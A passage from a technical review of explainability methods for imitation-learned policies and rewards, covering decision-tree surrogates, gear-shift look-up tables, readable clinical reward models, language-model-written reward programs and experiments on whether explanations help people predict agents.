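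The models for Ms. Pac-Man were trained on only 36 examples, one boundary state for each pair of the game's nine actions. Qian and colleagues nevertheless report that decision trees mostly scored close to the networks and sometimes above them. Linear regression did worst in most cases, which isn't surprising because it treats the action numbers as quantities. A result of 6.37 is read as action 6, for example, even though action 6 isn't between actions 5 and 7 in any meaningful sense.

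The simpler models' fidelity did not reliably predict their scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression matched its network in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched its network in only 54.7% of states but played better than the network. Qian and colleagues conclude that fidelity measures agreement, not skill. A tree's good score is therefore weak evidence that it explains the network.

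The match rates are also hard to interpret. The worked example for the logistic regression in Ms. Pac-Man contains equations for only four of the nine actions. The network may mostly choose a few actions, in which case a model could reach a high match rate by always picking the most common one. A comparison with such a model would have helped to check this. In Road Runner, some of the 18 actions probably have the same effect in many situations, so 54.7% may exaggerate the difference in behaviour.

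The more serious limitation is that the trees' inputs have no explicit meaning, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. They are 16 numbers that a convolutional network extracts from the picture. One path through a tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695, and then chooses action 7. These steps are easy to follow, but they don't show how the choice depends on ghosts or pellets. The tree in effect replaces only the last part of the network, and the part that interprets the picture remains as opaque as before. A tree built on the convolutional layers of xGAIL's taxi policy would have the same problem, but one built on named traffic statistics would not.

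### Copying from a fixed set of records

DAgger and VIPER have to question the teacher again and again. EXPLAIN, by Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, needs only one batch of recorded runs, together with the teacher's estimate of what each action was worth. It adjusts the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ by steps of

$$\nabla J(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

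The first term raises the average advantage of the surrogate's actions, as the teacher estimates it. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, reduces the squared difference between the surrogate's action probabilities and the teacher's. The surrogate is a linear model that computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and turns the sums into probabilities.

Dispoto and colleagues tested EXPLAIN on balancing a pole with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect. Imitation alone performed almost as well as the teacher. Adding the advantage term raised the average score and reduced its variation, presumably because the advantages showed which differences between actions were unimportant. Imitation alone was enough in a version of MountainCar with 50 actions, where small errors matter less.

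In one test, the teacher was a program that trades a financial asset. It used boosted decision trees, not a neural network, but was still too complex to read. A standard importance chart marked most of its inputs as important. EXPLAIN's linear copy depended mainly on two of them, the quantities that other traders were offering to buy and to sell at the best price. The copy bought when the buy quantity was larger and sold when the sell quantity was larger. Dispoto and colleagues describe its profits as satisfactory compared with the teacher's, in a simulation without transaction costs. The rule is a plausible summary of how the teacher made most of its money, though the teacher may have used the other inputs for finer decisions that a linear model can't represent.

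EXPLAIN has two drawbacks when applied to human records, although it seems suited to them because it works from a fixed batch. It learns only from states that the teacher visited, so compounding errors become a problem again. It also needs advantages, which for an imitator raise the same difficulties as VIPER's weights. If log-probabilities replaced the advantages, the first term would favour the most likely action in every state. At the corner where the driver goes west with probability 0.7, it would push the surrogate towards always going west, and only the second term would preserve the driver's occasional trips east.

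### A gear-shift policy as a look-up table

The car industry has a practical reason to copy networks into simpler models, because its safety standard for software does not cover machine learning. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) trained networks to choose gears for an automatic transmission in a simulated car, then converted the networks into look-up tables, which engineers already use.

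The network had three inputs, namely vehicle speed, engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. With so few, the researchers didn't need to run the policy to collect states. They took 100 values of each input, asked the network for a gear in all one million combinations, and fitted trees of limited depth. Every threshold in a tree becomes a dividing line in the table, so the number of entries is

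$$\prod_{i}(N_i+1)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of thresholds for input $i$. A tree in which each decision takes at most three questions had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

| Controller | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Table with 30 entries | 40.88 | 0 |
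| Existing controller | 38.76 | 8 |

A speed fault means the car strayed too far from the prescribed speed for more than a second. The table beats the existing controller on both measures, so it is a good product. But it is an incomplete explanation of the network, because it achieves only 27% of the network's improvement in fuel economy and so leaves out most of what the network does to save fuel. The researchers chose this tree because it was the smallest that beat the existing controller. Across 34 networks, trees needed a depth of about nine to reliably match the networks they copied, and the corresponding tables would be much larger.

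One entry in the table looked odd to the researchers. At high vehicle and engine speeds with the pedal less than halfway down, the table shifts down to fifth gear, while the neighbouring entry for slightly lower engine speeds stays in eighth. During a test drive, the table shifted down to fifth but the network stayed in eighth, so the odd entry was a side effect of keeping the tree small. Laflamme and colleagues present the discovery as a benefit of readability, since an engineer can change the 5 to an 8.

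That is a fair point if the table controls the car, because the table is then the policy and describes it exactly. But someone reading the table to understand the network would find a fault that the network doesn't have. A planner who reads a tree copied from a taxi policy is in the same position as this reader, and cares more about the driver than about the tree or the network.

### Measuring readability without people

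Tests with people are expensive, so researchers often use the size of a surrogate as a substitute for how readable it is. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, argue that counting nodes is too crude, because a person who wants to know one action doesn't read the whole tree. They measured two quantities:

- **Inference time**, the number of seconds a computer takes to work out one action, which stands for the effort of following a single decision.
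- **Policy size**, in bytes, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

These numbers normally depend on software optimizations as much as on the policy. Kohler and colleagues therefore first "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that performs every multiplication and comparison one after another. Without unfolding, policies of the same type received nearly the same values regardless of how many parameters they had.

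They made about 40,000 surrogates for 16 tasks, from CartPole to simulated robots and Atari games. The surrogates were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (which ask about weighted sums of features) and very small neural networks. The Atari surrogates received lists of object positions instead of images. DAgger generally produced better surrogates than copying the teacher's own runs, which agrees with Ross and colleagues' results.

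Trees were more readable than small networks when readability was measured by inference time, but when it was measured by size, a small network could be more readable than a tree with as many parameters. No type of model was best on every task. A small network gave the best combination of readability and score on a spacecraft-landing task, while a tree did in Pong.

More readable policies didn't always perform worse. In the landing task, simpler policies scored as well as complex ones up to a point, and only fairly simple policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can prevent a policy from learning irrelevant details. The number of inputs seems to matter most. Readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 numbers per state, and a running-robot task, which has 17, but no surrogate solved Seaquest, which has 180. Whether a task counts as solved depends on thresholds that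 the researchers partly set themselves, and they lowered some that they found too strict.

This evidence suggests that a taxi policy with 125 inputs, like cGAIL's, may be hard to copy in a readable form, and that xGAIL's policy, with more than 1,000 inputs, would be harder still. However, many of those inputs are the same statistic for neighbouring cells, so a researcher could summarise them, for example as the average traffic to the northeast.

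The two measures don't account for how much harder some operations are than others for people. A computer multiplies about as easily as it compares, but most people can answer "is the speed above 40?" much faster than they can multiply the speed by 30.83. The measures also ignore whether a policy's features mean anything to the reader, so a short tree about "feature 12" would count as highly readable. Kohler and colleagues judged the surrogates by the rewards they earned, so the benchmark shows how well readable policies can perform, but not how accurately they describe the networks they came from.

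### Copies of a reward network

Surrogates can also copy reward networks. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) makes the reward a tree from the start, but it also lists the few earlier attempts to explain finished reward functions. It describes 2019 work by Russell and Santos as an analysis of which features matter to a reward. A regression tree is a natural tool for such an analysis. It uses simple questions to divide state-action pairs into groups and gives each group the network's average score for those pairs.

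A small error in these averages can change what an agent learns. The shaped reward in the corridor with positions A, B and C gave 4.5 for moving from A to B, −4.0 for entering the goal from B, −0.5 for waiting at B and −5.0 for going back to A. Suppose a tree with only three groups puts the two ways of leaving B together and gives both their average, −4.5. The tree still accounts for 99% of the variance in the four rewards. But under its reward, walking back and forth between A and B forever is worth −2.4 from B, while entering the goal is worth −4.5, so an agent trained on this copy would never enter the goal.

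How closely the scores match is therefore a poor test of a reward surrogate. A researcher can instead train a policy on the surrogate's reward and compare its behaviour with the original policy's, or use the EPIC distance, which ignores potential shaping. It would also make sense to remove as much shaping as possible before fitting the tree, with a method like Jenner and Gleave's, so that the tree doesn't use up its few groups on potentials.

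With adversarially learned rewards, it also matters which function the tree copies. The reward of a well-trained GAIL model is nearly flat, so a tree with a single group may fit it very closely while revealing nothing. For AIRL, the tree should copy the state-only function $g$, since a copy of the unrestricted function $f$ would mostly describe the policy again.

### Faults that a copy hides or adds

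People often want an explanation because they suspect a network is faulty. A simplified copy is poorly suited to finding faults, because they are often the kind of detail that simplification removes. Suppose a taxi policy behaves absurdly in one state out of 200, near a closed bridge. A question about the bridge would raise a tree's fidelity by at most half a percentage point, so an algorithm with a limited number of questions will usually use them elsewhere. The resulting tree would look sensible and have a fidelity of 99.5%, but it would leave out the fault.

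A simpler model with perfect fidelity can still misstate the rule a network learned. The gridworld network of Michaud and colleagues rewarded the absence of a visible goal, but it agreed with the true rule on every recorded transition. If a researcher had fitted a tree to the network's scores on those transitions, using whether the agent stood on the goal as a feature, the tree could have matched the network completely and stated the true rule, and the researcher would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

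Copies can also introduce faults, like the downshift in the gear table. Bastani and colleagues found another when they tried to prove that their tree for a simplified Pong game never loses. The proof failed because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge. The original network didn't make this mistake, though the researchers point out that it may make others they couldn't find.

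Some of these problems can be partly fixed. A researcher who suspects a fault can add situations that would expose it, such as the gridworld without any goals, to the tree's training data. Reporting fidelity separately for different places and times would show where the copy is unreliable, which a single average hides. Disagreements between the tree and the network are also worth examining. If a small tree matches a taxi policy nearly everywhere except around the station in the evening, either the policy is doing something complicated there or it has learned something wrong, and researchers can experiment on the network to find out which.

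## Comparisons with rewards and policies built to be readable

If a readable copy of a network performs well enough, as the gear-shift table did, engineers can use it instead of the network. Some researchers instead choose a readable form for the reward or policy before training starts. Their experiments show how much accuracy this loses, and whether a readable model helps people understand the demonstrator better.

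### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions such as granting bail or treating a patient should rely on readable models, not on black boxes with post-hoc explanations. A simple explanation can't match a black box exactly, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Engineers also have to check two models instead of one when a decision goes wrong.

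Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on structured data, meaning measurements with meaningful names such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed false assumptions and problems in the data. Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

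Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal and puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The reply about accuracy is stronger for images and other rich inputs. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision, but expects that designers can make parts of such networks readable without losing accuracy. The taxi data seem closer to structured data, because although xGAIL processes its traffic maps as images, every number in them measures a named quantity, such as the pick-ups in one cell. In Shenzhen, a linear reward predicted drivers' choices as well as plain GAIL did, and a readable model could also use the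 pooled records and driver profiles that cGAIL uses.

Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. A readable reward shows what the model computes, but not whether the demonstrator wants what it rewards. The main evidence on that question comes from hospitals.

### A decision tree inside AIRL

In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) studied what clinicians aim for when they treat dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. They used the records of 16,502 patients at a Boston hospital. The clinicians' actions were doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

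The researchers kept AIRL's division of the reward into a state-only part and a shaping part, but replaced the state-only network with a kind of decision tree. The tree splits each measurement into ranges with learned boundaries and gives a reward to every combination of ranges, such as low blood pressure with low urine output. Intensive-care doctors had told the researchers that they think in such terms, for example by regarding a blood pressure as acceptable or concerning. A penalty on non-zero rewards limited the number of combinations a reader has to consider.

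AIRL normally lets the policy act during training, but it can't be allowed to treat real patients. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez instead predicted the result of each treatment from the records of similar patients who had received it. They also started from a policy that already imitated the clinicians, because the predictions are unreliable for treatments that clinicians rarely choose.

In MountainCar, the tree recovered a simple reward close to the known true one, while ordinary AIRL produced a jagged curve that was hard to interpret. A clinical expert examined the reward learned from the hospital data. He confirmed that parts of it made sense, including some measurements he might have forgotten to list as goals, and thought other parts could be artefacts. His feedback is useful, but it is one person's judgement of whether the reward agrees with what he already believes. If his colleagues had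 a habit he didn't know about, he might have dismissed its effect on the reward as an artefact.

The tree also grows too fast as measurements are added. With three ranges per measurement, five measurements give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and 29 would give about 69 trillion. Chang and colleagues note that the tree used only five measurements and was much less accurate than a neural network, at 64% against 71%. Making the model readable clearly reduced its accuracy, though much of the loss may come from using so few measurements.

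Doshi-Velez's group later tried a different way of keeping the description short. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues look for the few situations in which clinicians make very different choices, trace what followed from those choices, and recommend treatments for those situations only. This gives a readable policy but no account of what the clinicians wanted.

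### Additive rewards over predicted outcomes

Chang and colleagues avoided the explosion of combinations with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each measurement:

$$g(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is one measurement, $f_j$ is a curve the program learns for it, and $f_0$ is a constant. If a temperature of 37 °C contributes 0.5 and a high lactate level contributes −0.8, together they change the reward by −0.3, whatever the other measurements are. A reader can therefore plot each curve separately, so 29 measurements need only 29 plots.

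A linear model is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. It can represent "the warmer the better" or "the cooler the better", but not a preference for temperatures between 36 and 38 °C. An additive model can, because its curve can rise and then fall. But it can't represent combinations, such as low blood pressure mattering more when lactate is high, or a taxi driver avoiding traffic everywhere except around a market.

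The reward in the CAIRL model depends on the patient's predicted condition after the treatment, not the condition before it. Chang and colleagues argue that this is closer to how doctors think. A doctor gives a vasopressor to keep blood pressure above 65 over the next few hours, not simply because it is falling now.

Predicting these outcomes from hospital records is difficult because sicker patients receive stronger treatment and also do worse, so a naive model would conclude that strong treatment is harmful. To correct for this, the researchers gave each record the weight

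$$w = \frac{P(a)}{\pi_E(a|h)}$$

where $P(a)$ is how common the treatment is overall and $\pi_E(a|h)$ is its estimated probability given this patient's history $h$. Suppose a high dose makes up 5% of all treatments. A record of it then gets a weight of 0.1 if the patient was so ill that the dose had a probability of 50%, and a weight of 5 if the probability was only 1%. The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A doctor who reacts to how a patient looks would violate this condition, and the resulting errors in the predictions could appear in the reward as false preferences.

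The discriminator follows AIRL, with its log-odds given by

$$\ln\frac{D}{1-D} = g(s') + h(s') - h(s) - \ln \pi(a|s)$$

where $s'$ is the patient's next state, $g$ is the reward that people read, and $h$ is the shaping function. Both are additive models. If the first three terms add up to −1.0 and the policy gives the treatment a probability of 0.2, the log-odds are −1.0 + 1.61 = 0.61. The discriminator then considers it 65% likely that the record came from a clinician. Each curve consists of many small, smoothed decision trees, so the program can train it by gradient descent like a network.

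### A simulator with a known reward

Chang and colleagues first tested CAIRL on a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each of its 1,440 states combines coarse levels of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose with the patient's treatments and whether the patient has diabetes. The demonstrations came from the best possible policy for a reward the researchers had chosen, and the learner had a perfect model of how treatments change the patient. The true reward was additive in one version, with the middle of five glucose levels scoring highest, and linear in another.

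| True reward | Discount factor | Learned reward | Policy's return | Demonstrator's return | Distance from true curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.9 | Additive | −0.894 | −0.883 | 0.282 |
| Additive | 0.9 | Linear | −6.449 | −0.883 | 0.471 |
| Linear | 0.9 | Additive | 1.682 | 1.708 | 0.073 |
| Linear | 0.9 | Linear | 1.698 | 1.708 | 0.016 |
| Linear | 0.5 | Additive | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.195 |
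| Linear | 0.5 | Linear | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.343 |

The additive reward did well whatever the true reward was, and the linear one failed badly when the true reward was additive. But a good return didn't guarantee accurate curves. Chang and colleagues describe the linear model's curves as flat when the true reward was additive, so its distance of 0.471 is probably close to what a model that had learned nothing would score. The additive model's distance was only 40% lower, although its policy was almost perfect.

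The last row of the table is more worrying because the learned slope for glucose had the wrong sign. A reader would have concluded that the demonstrator was rewarded for low glucose when it was rewarded for high glucose. This happened even though the true reward was linear, the learned reward had the right form, and the policy earned almost exactly as much as the demonstrator. One possible reason is that the choice of treatment had little effect on glucose over the short period that mattered at this discount factor. The demonstrator's behaviour would then have contained little evidence of how glucose affected its reward.

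### Equal accuracy and opposite explanations

The hospital data came from 9,404 intensive-care stays, divided into two-hour steps. Fluids and vasopressors each had four dose levels, which gives 16 possible actions per step. The table shows how often each policy chose the clinicians' action on patients not used for training. Behaviour cloning did so 72.0% of the time.

| Form of reward | Reward for current state | Reward for predicted outcome |
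|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| Additive | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Neural network | 73.8% | 74.4% |

The readable rewards performed as well as the neural network, which Rudin would predict for structured data. But the linear and additive rewards imply conflicting things about what clinicians want, even though their accuracy differs by only 0.1 points.

| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
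|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Falls sharply above 2 | Rises with lactate |
| Systolic blood pressure | Low pressure scores low | The lower the better |
| Level of consciousness | Rises with consciousness | Falls with consciousness |
| Urine output | Low output scores low | Low output scores high |
| Bilirubin | Falls above 1.2 | Rises with bilirubin |

High lactate often means that tissues are getting too little oxygen, and high bilirubin suggests liver problems. A reader of the linear reward would therefore think that clinicians try to make patients less conscious and to damage their livers. The two rewards also conflict on blood oxygen, potassium and several other measurements. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a linear model can't represent a relationship, it compensates by changing the signs of the weights on correlated measurements.

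The two policies behaved differently, so this is not a case of different rewards producing the same behaviour, which theory allows. The policy trained on the linear reward gave fluids but never vasopressors, while the one trained on the additive reward gave both, in higher doses than clinicians did. The accuracy score did not reflect this difference. Clinicians probably gave no vasopressors in most two-hour steps, so a policy that never gives them is usually right. A comparison with a policy that always makes the most common choice would have shown how much of the 75% accuracy that simple strategy can achieve.

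Another experiment gives further reason to doubt accuracy as a test of the reward. A penalty that fell to zero over the first half of training kept the policy close to one learned by behaviour cloning. Training without this penalty reduced accuracy to 12.9%, not far above the 6% expected from random choice among 16 actions. The adversarial reward alone was evidently not enough to reproduce the clinicians' decisions. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can become accurate through this penalty and early stopping alone, so its accuracy shows little about whether the reward is right. Removing the shaping function, which theory requires for separating the reward from shaped versions of it, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

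### Checking the curves against medical guidelines

Since accuracy did not show which reward was better, Chang and colleagues compared the curves with medical knowledge. The additive reward rises as mean arterial pressure passes 65 and falls above 100, and it drops when lactate exceeds 2. Both patterns match a reward that clinicians designed for an earlier study. For most other measurements, the additive reward's curves roughly follow the normal ranges, while the linear reward often conflicts with them.

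This is good evidence that the linear reward is wrong, since doctors would not plausibly want a patient in a coma, but weaker evidence that the additive reward is right. Normal ranges describe healthy people, not what these clinicians wanted from fluids and vasopressors. Those treatments probably change bilirubin very little within two hours, so the records can hardly show what bilirubin level the clinicians wanted. A sensible curve may reflect a correlation between bilirubin and something the treatments do change.

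The ranges also vary in quality. Chang and colleagues took the one for bilirubin from WebMD and the one for inspired oxygen from Wikipedia. Their range for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is 2.1 to 8.5, which is correct in millimoles per litre. American hospitals usually report it in milligrams per decilitre, in which the normal range is roughly 6 to 24. Chang and colleagues count a sharp fall in the reward at about 8 as agreement with the guideline. If they didn't convert the records to millimoles per litre, the fall lies within the healthy range and the agreement is a coincidence.

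The additive reward also had evident faults, giving high scores to a systolic blood pressure of around 200, low blood oxygen, and a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues regard the blood pressure and oxygen scores as artefacts, and attribute the blood pressure score to the way tree-based curves stay flat. A program that treated patients according to this reward could be dangerous. A doctor can spot such a fault in a plot of the reward within seconds, but would probably miss it in a neural network.

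However, the same training produced both the curves that match the guidelines and the ones that don't. If researchers accept the matching curves as clinicians' goals and dismiss the others as artefacts, they can only confirm what they already believed. They could not learn, for example, that doctors in this hospital tolerated higher blood pressure than the guidelines recommend. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the doctors or look at how they treated patients whose pressure was already high.

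### Rewards written as programs

A reward can also be a formula or a short program. In a symbolic reward tree, for instance, the leaves are inputs and the branches are operations such as addition or taking the larger of two values. In *GRACE*, a study from Apple, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the reward in Python. Gradient descent can't improve a program, so they use an evolutionary search.

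1. The language model sees some of the demonstrator's trajectories and some from a random policy, and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. The search scores each program with the AIRL objective. It gives the better ones to the language model along with states that they score badly, asks for corrected versions, and keeps the best of the old and new programs.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the best program. The policy's trajectories can join the negative examples, and the search continues.

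If a policy still learns poorly, the researchers ask the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the demonstrator's trajectories. This can speed up learning, but the reward program, which people read as a description of the goal, then also contains hints about how to reach it.

The table gives average returns on four simulated robots. The numbers in brackets are demonstrations.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL (10) | GAIL (200) | AIRL (200) |
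|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Sapora and colleagues overstate their results when they write that GRACE consistently matches or outperforms the other methods. On Humanoid, GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations both beat it. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. On Walker, the GPT-4o version of GRACE came slightly behind AIRL. The differences on Hopper and Walker are small compared with the variation between training runs. The researchers don't state how many demonstrations GRACE received on these tasks, so we can't tell from the table whether it needed fewer.

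GRACE did much better in BabyAI, a gridworld with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". A single reward program for many tasks led to a success rate of 92%, compared with 31% for GAIL and 95% for the true reward. GRACE used eight demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. But GAIL's reward network received pictures, while GRACE's program received a table listing the object in each cell, so GRACE didn't have to learn to recognise a ball. Sapora and colleagues list pixels as the main weakness of their method. Any programmer would struggle to write a rule that recognises a cat from raw pixels.

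One BabyAI program gives a reward of 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance to the target. A reader can work out that an agent gets more reward by finishing the task than by staying near the target without ever facing it, because standing next to it gives 0.5 per step, or at most 50 in an episode of 100 steps. Nobody could do this calculation by looking at the weights of a GAIL discriminator.

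Readers can also notice what a reward program leaves out. In a task that requires opening two doors in a given order, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order. In a sorting task, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping the objects but didn't check where they landed. These programs fitted the examples without capturing the rule, as did the gridworld network that rewarded the absence of a goal, but their mistakes are visible in the code. Sapora and colleagues report that adding a suitable counterexample fixes such mistakes.

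The published program for Hopper is much less informative because its inputs are numbered rather than named. It rewards positive values of feature 5, which makes sense because that feature is normally the robot's forward speed. Its comments also describe a "strong bonus" for negative values of features 0 and 1, but the code penalizes them. A value of −1 for either feature lowers the reward by 2.5, while a value of +1 lowers it by 2.0. Someone who read only the comments would misunderstand the reward, even though all the code is available to read.

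The comments justify most terms by how the expert's values differ from the learner's. The program may therefore describe what separated the two during training more than what the expert was trying to do. A GAIL discriminator has the same limitation. Sapora and colleagues judged for themselves how readable the programs were and didn't test whether other people could use them to predict a reward.

### Policies that are readable in part

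When readable models can't handle the input, designers can make one part of a network readable and leave the rest opaque. InfoGAIL does this with a code that represents driving style. Li and colleagues recorded 80 demonstrations of a simulated car overtaking another on the left or right, and trained InfoGAIL on camera images without labels for the side the driver had chosen. The network that recovers the code from behaviour then correctly classified 81.9% of the demonstrator's state-action pairs, compared with 50% for chance, 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for a network trained with the correct labels.

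Plain GAIL blended the two styles. Its car overtook on the right and then swerved to the left, because its discriminator scored single moments rather than whole manoeuvres. The code therefore improves the policy as well as giving people a label they can read. Li and colleagues could check the label because they knew which side each driver had chosen. This check would be impossible for taxi drivers, whose styles nobody has labelled. The code also identifies only how a person drives and doesn't explain why they drive that way.

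A more recent driving model, HGIL, shows how other road users influence its predictions. Tabatabaie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Heterogeneous Graph-based Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Simulation*, trained it with an adversarial objective on 35,000 recorded driving scenes and tested it on another 5,000. The model represents nearby vehicles, pedestrians and stretches of lane as separate objects. It gives each group an attention weight, a number that determines how strongly the group contributes to the car's next movements, then weights individual objects in the same way. On average, its predicted position after three seconds was 2.88 metres from the real one, compared with 3.01 metres for the best competing model, so the readable attention weights didn't reduce accuracy.

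Tabatabaie and colleagues tested the weights with two measures. Sparsity is the share of objects without a weight above 0.7. It was high, at 0.83 and 0.86 for the two kinds of attention, but competing weights sum to 1, so at most one of them can exceed 0.7. Fidelity here means the relative change in error after removing the objects with high weights, not a surrogate's match rate. HGIL scored 0.58 and 0.44, ahead of two other attention methods at 0.39 and 0.32. This suggests that the marked objects do affect the output, but the formula uses the absolute change, so the score also rises when removing an object improves the prediction.

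The remaining evidence is a few pictures, including one in which the model gives weight to a pedestrian approaching a crossing. Attention weights have the same limitation as importance maps, because a high weight on the pedestrian is compatible with braking, swerving or speeding up to pass first. Tabatabaie and colleagues could have moved the pedestrian away from the crossing in the same scene and checked whether the car still slowed down.

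## Studies with people who read or rely on the explanations

Someone who learns that HGIL gives a pedestrian a high weight might predict that the car will brake, notice that the model has given the weight to the wrong person, or decide when to take the wheel. Only experiments with people can show whether the weights help them do these things. Most such experiments have used game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning, not adversarial imitators.

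### Four outcomes

An explanation can help people in several ways, and each needs its own test. The outcomes below are for a policy network that imitates a taxi driver.

- **Prediction:** a reader can tell where the policy will send the cab next.
- **Fault-finding:** an engineer notices that the policy behaves absurdly near a closed bridge.
- **Learning a strategy:** a new driver finds passengers sooner, without the program's help.
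- **Appropriate reliance:** a driver who receives the policy's advice follows it when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong.

Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone may predict every turn without noticing that many of them are bad.

Researchers often instead ask people how clear or satisfying they find an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that the answers are only opinions and can vary with the wording of the questions and who answers them. A false explanation can also seem as clear as a true one. A low rating may be a sign that nobody will bother to read an explanation, but ratings measure none of the four outcomes.

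*ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts car crashes from a simulated highway task, along with explanations of what went wrong. The method being tested produced alternative sequences of actions that would have avoided the crash. These sequences did not help people diagnose or correct the failures, but people rated them higher than the other explanations on every measure of quality.

### Predicting the next move

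*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 124 people, recruited at Oregon State University, who had not studied computer science or AI. The participants watched a program play a simple war game. At each of 14 decision points, the program had to attack one of four areas. Participants predicted which area it would attack, then saw what it did. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

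One group saw importance maps. Another saw reward bars, which split the total reward the program predicted for an action into parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A third group saw both, and the control group saw neither.

No explanation made people reliably better at predicting. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and didn't improve during the session. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly predicted an attack by assuming the program would choose the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the group with both explanations also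 ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

The explanations did help when participants described, at the end of the session, how the program made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. But the marking scheme was based on four principles the designers wanted the program to follow, such as attacking large, healthy targets, and other correct observations earned only small bonuses. A high score therefore mainly shows that someone understood the intended strategy, which may differ from what the network learned.

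Other studies also found that importance maps gave little help with prediction. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted the next move in Pac-Man no better with maps that marked the important objects than with plain screenshots. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), maps helped people learn some of the features that an image classifier responded to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

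Written explanations have done better. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted a program's next move in a simulated search-and-rescue task, first without an explanation and then with one. A language model wrote each explanation from the decision's path through a decision tree, a surrogate for the program's policy. The explanations quadrupled the odds of a correct prediction, so someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80% of the time. People predicted about as well with them as with explanations by a human expert, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

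Two features of this design probably favour the explanations. People always predicted without an explanation first, so they had more time to think about the situation before their second attempt. An explanation of a single decision can also give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers note that a next-action test is fair only if the explanation doesn't mention the action, which rules out many natural explanations. In a stricter test, readers would predict the policy's choice in a new situation.

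Much of the other work on written explanations doesn't test readers. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, had language models explain the actions of programs that balance a pole or land a spacecraft. Human annotators and another language model judged whether each explanation was logical and whether it agreed with importance scores calculated from the policy. Extra training raised small models' scores for sound logic by 58% on average. That makes the explanations more trustworthy as descriptions, but it doesn't show that anyone can use them to predict what the program will do.

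People may also predict a policy's behaviour better after seeing it act in unfamiliar situations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested this in a small gridworld. Participants watched ten runs of a policy, then had to recognise its behaviour when it started in a different room.

| Runs shown to participants | Recognised the policy's behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
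|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4% | 63% |
| Critical moments | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual starting points | 36% | 69% |

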